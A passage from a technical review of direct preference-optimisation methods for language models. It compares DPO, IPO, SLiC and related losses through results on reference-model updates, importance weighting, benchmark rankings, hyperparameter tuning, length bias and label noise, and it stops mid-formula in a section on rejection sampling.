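In the gold-model experiment, changing the loss left the relation between KL and quality much the same. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, changed the reference model instead. In one version of their method, the current policy replaces the reference after a fixed number of steps. In the other, every step moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's.

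Each replacement of the reference resets ρ to zero on every pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues reason that DPO's loss flattens as the gap grows, so a policy that has begun to lower the probability of the preferred responses has difficulty raising it again, and a reset restores the curvature. They tested this on the small tree of choices from Rafailov and colleagues' study, with 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while the versions with an updated reference moved it back towards the preferred sequence. The explanation fits DPO better than IPO, whose loss has the same curvature at every gap, though Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that IPO may have a similar problem.

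They then trained Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared 500 outputs from each new policy with outputs from the same method using a fixed reference. Replacing the reference every 512 steps won more often than it lost in ten of the 12 comparisons across DPO and IPO. The best result was 52.5 per cent wins and 38.2 per cent losses, for IPO on summaries at 6.9 billion parameters. Gradual updating, which moved the reference 60 per cent of the way towards the current policy at each step, won more often than it lost in only five of 12. The sampling error on the difference between wins and losses is about eight points either way, so many of these results could be due to chance.

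The results depended heavily on how often the reference was replaced. DPO lost 59.6 per cent of comparisons on summaries and won 30.4 per cent when the 2.8-billion-parameter model's reference was replaced every 64 steps. Yet the researchers chose to replace it every 32 steps for Llama 3 8B, and this worked well. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts. "Base" models started from the pretrained Llama 3, with SFT on public conversations, and "Instruct" models started from Meta's own chat version.

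| Model and benchmark | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, updated | IPO, fixed reference | IPO, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.7% | 14.4% | 28.1% |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 20.2% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 34.5% |

The fixed-reference figures come from Meng and colleagues, whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so some of the improvement may reflect differences in tuning. Longer answers may also have contributed. On AlpacaEval 2, the Instruct model trained with DPO gained 9.3 points before correction for length and only 2.5 after.

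Updating the reference also shrank the difference between DPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2, from a DPO lead of about four or five points to half a point or less. A likely reason is that frequent resets keep ρ close to zero, where both losses push every pair apart with almost constant strength. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO's target gap to limit how far the policy can move from the original model. The resets remove this limit, because after each one the target is again a full 1/(2τ) away.

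The policies did move further, and the evidence that this was harmless comes from the 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated its answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. At low KL, fixed and updated references gave similar scores. At higher KL, the scores for DPO and IPO dropped with a fixed reference, but stayed up and reached a higher peak with an updated one. The benefit was modest, since all the averages fell within about one point of each other, but it indicates that the KL at which quality begins to fall differs between training methods.

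### Weighting pairs by the current policy

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, keep the original reference model and change how much each pair counts. They want the offline penalty to approximate RLHF's KL penalty without generating new responses. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Here it multiplies the loss on each pair by

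w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

If the reference model produced the stored responses and could produce everything the policy can, the weighted penalty has the same average gradient as the KL penalty. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients pointed in similar directions at every β the researchers tried. Without the weights, the penalty's gradient diverged from the KL penalty's as β shrank, and the two sometimes pointed in opposing directions.

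Because w is a ratio of the probabilities of whole texts, it can become so large that a few pairs dominate training. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap it. (Their formula has "max" where the description calls for "min".) In their tests, a cap of e (about 2.7) worked best. Lower caps limited the policy's improvement, while much higher ones let a few pairs dominate.

The weights also act as a form of early stopping on pairs whose responses the policy has become much less likely to produce. If both responses in a pair fall to a tenth of their original probability, w drops to 0.01 and the pair almost stops affecting the policy. The weighting does not restore the probability of those responses, and it still provides no information about the new responses that have gained the probability they lost.

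Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that the offline penalty pushes down the probability of both stored responses, more strongly as the policy drifts. One term of its gradient has this effect, but the other can offset it. When all the stored responses have lost the same amount of log-probability, every ρ is zero and the two terms cancel. In that case, the penalty is better described as failing to counteract the drift than as causing it.

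They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the data and judge the results. With β = 0.01, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined. Adding an SFT loss or a length penalty did not prevent this. The weighted version settled at a KL of about 30 and did not decline over two epochs. Of the other remedies they tried, only chi-squared preference optimisation also avoided over-optimisation at this β. With β = 0.1, the weighted policy moved further from its reference than the others and still had the highest win rate, so the weights do more than strengthen regularisation.

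Results on dialogue and general instructions varied more. The first two columns give win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, averaged over three runs. The last column gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| DPO with an SFT loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
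| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% |

The weights improved on ordinary DPO by about three points with both dialogue judges. The length penalty came second with the reward model as judge and last with GPT-4o mini, so a remedy's apparent value can depend on the judge. The derivation also applies to IPO and any other smooth loss on βρ, but the preprint reports results only for DPO, so it is unclear whether the weights would help IPO, which already slows down as a pair approaches its target.

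## Benchmark comparisons and why their rankings disagree

The over-optimisation studies tracked quality throughout training. Most other comparisons report how each method's best model scores on public benchmarks, and their rankings conflict. DPO clearly beats IPO in one widely cited comparison from 2024, but the two are nearly level in a more recent one that used much the same training data.

### The main comparisons

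Three benchmarks recur, and all use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with and without a correction for length. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to 500 technical problems with an older GPT-4's answers, without a length correction. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and the judge rates the answers from 1 to 10.

In January 2024, Hugging Face published an early comparison of DPO, IPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that can learn from single responses marked good or bad. It used two 7-billion-parameter models. One had been through SFT only and was trained on UltraFeedback, and the other was a finished chat model, OpenHermes 2.5. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the guide to the code, lists ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9, all at the same learning rate. On MT-Bench, IPO scored about the same as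 DPO and higher than KTO, but only after Hugging Face had corrected its IPO code and rerun the experiments.

The comparison that includes all three methods is by Meng and colleagues, later in 2024. They were testing their own method, SimPO, which applies a logistic loss to log-probabilities averaged over tokens and needs no reference model. Their "Base" models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had been through SFT and were then trained on UltraFeedback. Their "Instruct" models were the developers' own chat versions. Each wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst as a training pair. They tested SLiC as SLiC-HF, with the SFT term on the preferred response.

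In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and one other method from three starting points: the pretrained model, the same model after SFT, and Mistral's own chat version. They used the same β and learning rate throughout.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of DPO and IPO, and comes from some of the researchers who proposed updating the reference model. They tuned eight methods on instructions, Reddit summaries and mathematics, with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The instruction and summary experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

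The table gives length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2. The mathematics figures are average accuracy over six sets of problems.

| Study | Starting model | Measure | DPO | IPO | SLiC version and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1% | 11.8% | SLiC-HF, 10.9% |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 20.3% | SLiC-HF, 24.1% |
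| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 14.4% | SLiC-HF, 12.3% |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 35.6% | SLiC-HF, 26.9% |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, pretrained | MT-Bench | 4.92 | 3.11 | Not tested |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | MT-Bench | 6.75 | 6.18 | Not tested |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.60 | Not tested |
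| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | Summary win rate | 91.2% | 91.4% | Not tested |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | Not tested |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 28.2% | Not tested |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | Mathematics | 30.2% | 30.0% | Not tested |
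| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B after SFT | Mathematics | 32.8% | 32.3% | Not tested |

DPO leads IPO by 3.3 to 6.5 points in Meng and colleagues' results, but in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results the largest difference is 1.4 points, in IPO's favour. The two sets of results differ most for IPO on Mistral 7B after SFT. Meng and colleagues reported a score of 11.8 per cent, while Gorbatovski and colleagues later reported 24.5 per cent, the highest of the eight methods they compared. The later study's SFT model had scored lower before preference training (6.9 per cent against 8.4).

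SLiC-HF trails DPO in all four of its rows and beats IPO in one. None of these studies includes the normalised hinge. The evidence on that loss comes from the over-optimisation experiments, where Tang and colleagues found that it performed about as well as DPO and IPO in direct comparisons.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the shape of the loss mattered less than whether it compares the two responses at all. DPO and IPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between two scores. Pointwise losses raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's in separate terms. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four pairwise methods scored an average of 5.1 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the four pointwise ones. None of the other 69 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four gave the first group as large an advantage. On the 3-billion-parameter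 model, the difference was half a point.

They suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by also correcting the general level of the scores for each prompt, which pairwise losses ignore. In a toy experiment with very small neural networks, pointwise losses fell behind only when the data contained shifts affecting all of a prompt's scores and the network was medium-sized. The smallest networks did about equally badly under both kinds of loss, and the larger ones had more than enough capacity. If this is right, pairwise losses benefit from ignoring the general level of the scores, although this also lets both responses in a pair lose probability.

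### How widely each study searched

A method can lose a comparison because the researchers tried the wrong settings for it. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each method and up to four learning rates, and published the settings that worked best. Their β for IPO is the τ of the IPO paper. The last column gives a quarter of DPO's best β, which is the τ that should match it near the start of training.

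| Model and task | DPO's best β | IPO's best τ | τ predicted from DPO's β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.00075 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.00125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |

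The prediction is within a factor of 2.5 every time, which is close given that neighbouring values in the search were often five times apart and the best learning rates also differed. This suggests that tuned DPO and tuned IPO constrain the model to its reference about equally strongly.

The best values also vary between tasks, by a factor of about 30 for DPO and 50 for IPO. A comparison at one fixed value is therefore weak evidence of which loss is better. Saeidi and colleagues set β to 0.1 for every method and did not search for the best values. For Mistral 7B, 0.1 is 20 times the best value for DPO in the newer study and 100 times the best τ for IPO. The best values might have been different in Saeidi and colleagues' set-up, because they updated the model after every eight pairs instead of every 128, or about 7,900 times in one pass instead of 480.

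Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 18 combinations of β and learning rate each for DPO and IPO on the Llama models, so both methods had equally large searches. The searches may still have missed the best settings. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both methods did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. One of the pointwise methods, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning, originally had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it, the method's win rate rose by 43.4 points on summaries and by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval 2 gain is larger than any difference between DPO and IPO in the table.

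Researchers who propose a method also have more reason to find good settings for it than for its rivals. Meng and colleagues report that they tuned every method thoroughly, and they found SimPO 3.8 points ahead of DPO on Llama 3 8B Base. In the 2026 comparison, SimPO led DPO by only 0.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and was half a point behind IPO. The models differ slightly, so tuning may not explain the whole change, but it is still the most likely reason that IPO, which neither group invented, did so much better in the 2026 comparison.

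### Summing or averaging over tokens

IPO's score also depends on whether the code sums log-probabilities over tokens, as in the IPO paper, or averages them. Hugging Face's library summed them at first. During the January 2024 comparison, Hugging Face consulted the method's inventors, concluded that the code should take the average, and changed it. Argilla, a data-labelling company, told readers of its tutorial *RLHF and alternatives* that, because of this discrepancy, they needed the library's development version to use IPO.

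The change is much larger than it sounds. Suppose both responses in a pair have 200 tokens and the library's β is 0.1, which makes the target 5.

| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Target gap per token | 0.025 | 5 |
| Target gap over the whole response | 5 | 1,000 |
| Push left at a whole-response gap of 10 | −100% (pulls the gap back) | 99% |

When IPO uses summed log-probabilities, training already narrows a gap of 10. When it uses averages, training still widens the gap almost as strongly as before, and the target of 5 per token is practically out of reach, so with these settings it no longer limits the gap. If the reference model gives the preferred response an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, training can raise that average by at most 0.5, because no probability can exceed 1. The rejected response's average would have to fall by the other 4.5, which would make each of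 its tokens about 90 times less likely on average.

For responses of equal length, averaging over n tokens has the same effect on the target as dividing β by n. This probably explains why the correction helped IPO. Hugging Face tested ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9. With sums, even the smallest is ten times the τ of 0.001 that Gorbatovski and colleagues, who used sums, found best for instructions. With averages over 200 tokens, the ten values are equivalent to a range from 0.00005 to 0.0045 with sums, which includes 0.001. The improvement therefore doesn't show that averaging is the better formula, because the correction moved the search to a range where IPO works well. IPO with sums did as well as DPO once the search included small enough values.

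The comparison by Saeidi and colleagues is hard to interpret for the same reason. Their paper gives IPO's formula with sums, but they trained with Hugging Face's library, and the effect of β = 0.1 depends on which version they used. IPO would have constrained the model about four times as tightly as DPO if the library used sums, but about 50 times as loosely as DPO if it used averages over 200 tokens.

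When responses differ in length, averaging does more than rescale β. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training has lowered the log-probability of each by 10. The summed gap is zero, but the averaged gap is −10/300 + 10/100, or about 0.07. This counts as progress under the loss, although the policy has not changed the odds between the two responses. If the lengths were swapped, the same change would count as a step backwards. IPO's derivation does not cover this case, since it starts from a KL penalty on the probabilities of whole responses.

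Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, rather than summing them, matters most for losses without a reference model. When Meng and colleagues replaced SimPO's averages with sums, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent on Mistral Base and from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent on Mistral Instruct, and the model produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO with sums, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. DPO also uses sums, but dividing by the reference model's probability removes part of the length bias.

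SLiC-HF has neither protection, and it scored 10.9 per cent on Mistral Base, close to SimPO with sums. The normalised hinge has the same partial protection as DPO, so SLiC-HF's weak results here do not reliably predict how the normalised version would perform.

### The model that training starts from

The ranking of DPO and IPO also changed with the starting model. Saeidi and colleagues found that DPO beat IPO on MT-Bench by 1.81 points when training began from the pretrained model and by 0.57 after SFT, but IPO led by 0.09 when training began from Mistral's chat version. The order also changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

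| Starting model | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 33.6% | 38.1% |

Without SFT, models trained with DPO or IPO wrote worse chat answers than the model trained with SFT alone. KTO and Contrastive Preference Optimisation (CPO) did much better, with MT-Bench scores of 6.10 and 6.06. CPO adds an SFT loss on the preferred responses to a logistic loss, so the model learns to write those responses as well as to rank them. DPO and IPO only widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses relative to the reference model, and a pretrained model is a poor reference for conversation. SLiC-HF also includes an SFT term, which might help in the same way, but Saeidi and colleagues did not test SLiC-HF. An SFT term cannot be the only remedy, because KTO scored well without one.

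These differences shrink after a small amount of SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 100 per cent of about 208,000 conversations, then applied each method with its best settings. With 10 per cent of the conversations, the methods reached at least 95 per cent of their scores with the full set. Below about 5 per cent, DPO and IPO generally did better than the other methods. The apparent contradiction with the failure from the pretrained Mistral model may arise because even 1 per cent of the conversations is more than 2,000 examples, and because each method in this test had its own tuned β.

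The starting model also affects where SLiC-HF ranks. SLiC-HF beat IPO by 3.8 points when training started from Mistral Instruct, but trailed it by 8.7 points with Llama 3 Instruct, where it improved on the starting model by less than a point. The Base and Instruct experiments also used different preference data, because the Instruct models generated their own responses.

### The judge's taste for length

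Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, and only some benchmarks correct for this. For example, on Mistral Instruct, CPO beat DPO by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 before the length correction but lost by 3.0 points after it. CPO also beat DPO by 6.3 points on Arena-Hard. CPO's answers were on average about 50 per cent longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer answers because it has no length penalty.

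The correction also affects the comparison between DPO and IPO. The table gives DPO's lead over IPO in percentage points, with a negative number where IPO was ahead.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.6 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 1.3 | 3.8 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

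DPO's lead is larger after the correction in every row, which suggests that length accounted for more of IPO's wins than of DPO's. On Llama 3 Base, the winner depends on the benchmark. Length can't fully explain the disagreement, because DPO leads there even without the correction. Arena-Hard's problems are also more technical, so the two methods may have different strengths.

SLiC-HF gains even more from uncorrected scores. On Mistral Instruct, it was 2.7 points behind DPO with the correction and 0.3 behind without it. On Arena-Hard, the same model scored higher with SLiC-HF than with either DPO or IPO, and the lead over DPO was 2.6 points.

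### Differences smaller than the noise

Some rankings depend on differences that a second run could easily reverse. The 2026 comparison used 500 summaries, so IPO's 91.4 per cent and DPO's 91.2 per cent differ by one summary.

MT-Bench is especially imprecise because it has so few questions. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 160 answers has a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.22. IPO's lead of 0.09 when training starts from Mistral Instruct is well below 0.22, while DPO's leads from the other two starting points are well above it. Meng and colleagues also found that MT-Bench separated the methods poorly. Its GPT-4 scores put IPO first of the three on Llama 3 Instruct, where IPO was nearly five points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2. *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects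 newsletter article about early models trained with DPO, likewise says that the differences in MT-Bench score during the search for the Zephyr model's settings were of a size that researchers often regard as noise.

In the 2026 comparison, each AlpacaEval 2 score for the 8-billion-parameter models has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. If the errors of two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so IPO's lead of 1.4 could well be chance. The same models scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, about 19 per cent. On MT-Bench, with the newer model Kimi K2.5 as judge, DPO was slightly ahead, by 5.31 to 5.22.

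Picking the best of many runs also overstates a method's performance. If 18 equally good runs had independent errors of 0.8 points, the best would appear about 1.5 points better than it really was. To guard against a single lucky run, Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best runs. On the 8-billion-parameter model, these averages were 27.1 per cent for IPO and 26.2 for DPO, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7 among the three runs, so there is no reliable difference between the two methods.

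A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so no judge is needed. DPO was ahead by 0.2 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.5 with the larger one. The standard deviation of the scores across four random seeds was 0.25 to 0.35 points. The 0.5-point lead might therefore be real, but the seeds seem to have changed only the sampling of answers, so the standard deviation would not include variation between training runs.

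Noise of this size cannot explain DPO's leads of 3.3 to 6.5 points in the comparison by Meng and colleagues. Those leads probably reflect real differences between the particular models the team trained, but the later results suggest that another search over settings would not produce the same models.

Reporting errors can also change a ranking. Saeidi and colleagues give DPO an average of 65.6 per cent on seven reasoning tests after SFT, the lowest of their four methods. The seven scores in the same table average 68.3 per cent, which puts DPO second. Saeidi and colleagues also describe KTO as the best method on MT-Bench, but in their figures DPO scores highest after SFT and IPO scores highest when training starts from the chat version.

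### What developers of released models use

When developers of recent open models report using one of the three losses, it is usually DPO. Meta said in April 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. The Allen Institute for AI reported using DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, released later that year. For SmolLM 3, also from 2025, Hugging Face instead used Anchored Preference Optimisation, a relative of DPO that treats the preferred and rejected responses separately. None of the three developers reported using IPO or SLiC for these models.

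This is weak evidence that DPO works better, partly because DPO had a head start. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that it took until about the autumn of 2023 for researchers to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, two open models released that autumn, then prompted many similar projects. IPO's paper appeared only that October, so developers had a recipe with published settings for DPO first. DPO is also the default loss in Hugging Face's trainer, while developers who want IPO have to select it and find a suitable β.

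Developers also rarely have time to compare losses fairly. According to Interconnects, research labs commonly move quickly to whichever setting scores highest, even when the differences may be noise. A released model's quality also depends on its pretraining, its SFT data, the preference pairs and any reinforcement learning that follows, so a good model trained with DPO might have been just as good with IPO.

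SmolLM 3 has only 3 billion parameters, so its developer's choice of loss is weak evidence about what works best for larger models. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested one form of that loss, APO-Zero, among other pointwise methods. On AlpacaEval 2, APO-Zero scored 10.4 per cent with their 3-billion-parameter model, a point behind DPO. With their 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 23.2 per cent, nearly four points behind DPO and five behind IPO.

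## How noisy labels and freshly sampled responses change the comparison

The benchmark studies mostly varied the loss and kept the data fixed. But the comparison between DPO, IPO and SLiC also depends on how many of the labels are wrong and whether the responses come from the policy being trained or from other models.

### How random errors move each target

Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B, and random errors then flip 20 per cent of the labels. The share of labels for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent. The table shows the best value of βρ for an isolated pair under each loss, before and after these errors.

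| Raters who prefer A | Labels for A after errors | DPO | IPO | Normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 1 → 1 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 → 1.05 | 0.80 → 0.48 | 1 → 1 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 → 1.35 | 0.98 → 0.59 | 1 → 1 |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite → 1.39 | 1 → 0.60 | 1 or more → 1 |

For the 90 per cent preference, DPO's target falls by 52 per cent and IPO's by 40 per cent, while the hinge's does not move. If errors flip a share ε of the labels, the share for A changes from p to p′, where

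p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

IPO's target is 2p − 1, so the errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here, on every pair. A developer who knew the error rate could undo this by multiplying β by 0.6. DPO's target shrinks proportionally more when raters are closer to unanimous, so no single change to β restores all of its targets.

The hinge loss's target depends only on which response gets the majority of labels. Random errors at a rate below one half don't change which response that is if labels are unlimited, but they weaken the push towards the target by reducing the steepness of the average slope below it from −0.8 to −0.48.

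The hinge's target is less reliable when there are few labels. With five labels per pair, the majority favours the wrong response about 1 per cent of the time without label errors and 11 per cent of the time with them. If one flipped label turns a 3–2 vote into a 2–3 vote, the hinge's target changes from 1 to −1, while IPO's changes only from 0.2 to −0.2.

### One label and one pass

Most datasets have a single label per pair, so a flipped label counts as unanimous support for the wrong response. The target for that pair becomes −1 under IPO, −1 or less under the hinge loss, and minus infinity under DPO. The targets in the table apply only if the network averages conflicting labels across similar pairs.

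A network that sees each pair once may not get close to any target. When ρ is zero, each loss pushes every pair equally hard in the direction of its label. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, their pushes cancel those of another 20 per cent, leaving 60 per cent of the original average push under all three losses. Random errors should therefore slow DPO, IPO and the hinge by the same proportion early in training.

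Over many passes through the data, a large network can memorise the wrong labels. Suppose it has learned βρ = 1 in favour of the better response, but the pair is labelled the wrong way round. DPO then pushes towards the wrong answer 1.5 times as hard as at the start of training, IPO twice as hard and the hinge as hard as before. On a correctly labelled pair with the same βρ, DPO pushes about half as hard as at the start, and IPO and the hinge don't push at all. Wrong labels therefore come to dominate the gradient under all three losses.

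### Losses that cancel random errors

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose losses for which f(z) + f(−z) is a constant, K. If errors flip a share ε of the labels, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)f(z) + εf(−z) = (1 − 2ε)f(z) + εK

For some losses, such as the sigmoid loss σ(−z), label errors scale the loss down and add a constant. Neither change affects which model minimises the loss, even if the model is too small to fit every pair. The sigmoid loss also flattens out when a label strongly contradicts the model, so that label has little influence.

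The normalised hinge has the same property between z = −1 and z = 1, where f(z) + f(−z) is always 2. This also explains why its target does not move. Outside that range the sum grows. The ramp loss keeps the sum constant for all z by halving the hinge and capping it at 1. For DPO and IPO, the sum grows as z moves away from zero in either direction.

The guarantee covers errors that occur at random across pairs. Nishimori and colleagues extend it to errors that are more common in one direction, and give the example of an annotator who always prefers one model's responses. But their proof doesn't cover this example, because it requires error rates below one half and the annotator mislabels every pair in which the other model did better. Any loss that fits such labels will learn the annotator's bias. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the pair, since people make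 more mistakes when two responses are similar.

### Tests with flipped labels

The first experiment trained a small network to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. The network made 100 passes through 10,000 pairs, with labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model. The table gives accuracy on new pairs.

| Loss | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in DPO) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
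| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The hinge loss's fixed target gave it no advantage over the logistic loss. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, and training with any of these losses would produce the right order given unlimited data. The decline in accuracy therefore probably comes from memorising wrong labels. The experiment did not include IPO's squared loss.

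The second experiment trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs, either from Anthropic's dialogues or from UltraFeedback. Preference training used each pair once, with β set to 0.1. GPT-4o mini compared the trained model's answers with reference responses, and the results are averages over ten sets of sampled answers.

| Method | Dialogue: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
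|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

DPO's win rate fell by only about five points on each dataset when 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, even though flipping that many cuts the average push towards the preferred response to a fifth of its original size. These win rates include whatever the SFT model had achieved before DPO training.

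Robust DPO uses the known error rate to correct the loss:

[(1 − ε)f(z) − εf(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals DPO's loss on the clean labels, so with unlimited data it would restore the target of 2.20 in the earlier example. In practice it never differed from ordinary DPO by more than half a point, so the shrinking target probably wasn't what lowered DPO's win rate. Conservative DPO, which assumes some labels are wrong, did no better than DPO either.

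The sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no labels flipped, and by 2.5 and 5.2 points with 40 per cent flipped. The initial lead may be due to errors in the original labels, or β = 0.1 may suit the sigmoid loss better. The language-model experiment left out IPO and the hinge loss, so it does not test the prediction that the hinge loss resists random errors best.

### Labels from small models

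Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested DPO and IPO with a more realistic source of errors. They trained a small model on 30 per cent of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs, which they used to train a much larger model. The score is the share of the large model's answers that a separate reward model rated above those of its SFT version. The table averages scores over three datasets, with one run for each entry.

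| Large model and method | Human labels | Small model's labels | Small model's labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT 13B, robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

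DPO and IPO always differ by less than two points on the same labels, which is too little to rank them from single runs.

The results in the middle column are surprisingly good, given that on Anthropic's data the small models trained in this way agreed with the human labels only about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. If the disagreements were random flips, only about 5 per cent of the average push would remain. The small models' errors probably follow patterns that a larger model can learn. The measure may also make these labels look better than they are, because each SFT baseline was trained on the responses that its own labels marked as preferred, and poorer labels could produce a baseline that is easier to beat.

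The confidence weight is 2p − 1, where p is the small model's estimated probability that its label is right. This is the target IPO would have if many raters judged the pair and a share p of them agreed with the label. Weighting the loss gives the pair the same initial gradient as splitting its label in that proportion, but leaves IPO's target at 1, so long training can still overfit a doubtful pair. The improvement in the last column doesn't come from the weights alone, because for that column Afzali and colleagues also trained the small models as reward models, which agreed with people about 64 per cent of the time.

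### Pairs from a better policy

Changing the source of the responses has a larger effect. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the normalised hinge, argue that pairs sampled from the optimal policy are the best for estimating it. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, but statistical rejection sampling approximates it using the SFT model and a model that ranks responses.

The method generates 64 candidate responses to a prompt and accepts each with probability

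exp((r − r_max)/β)

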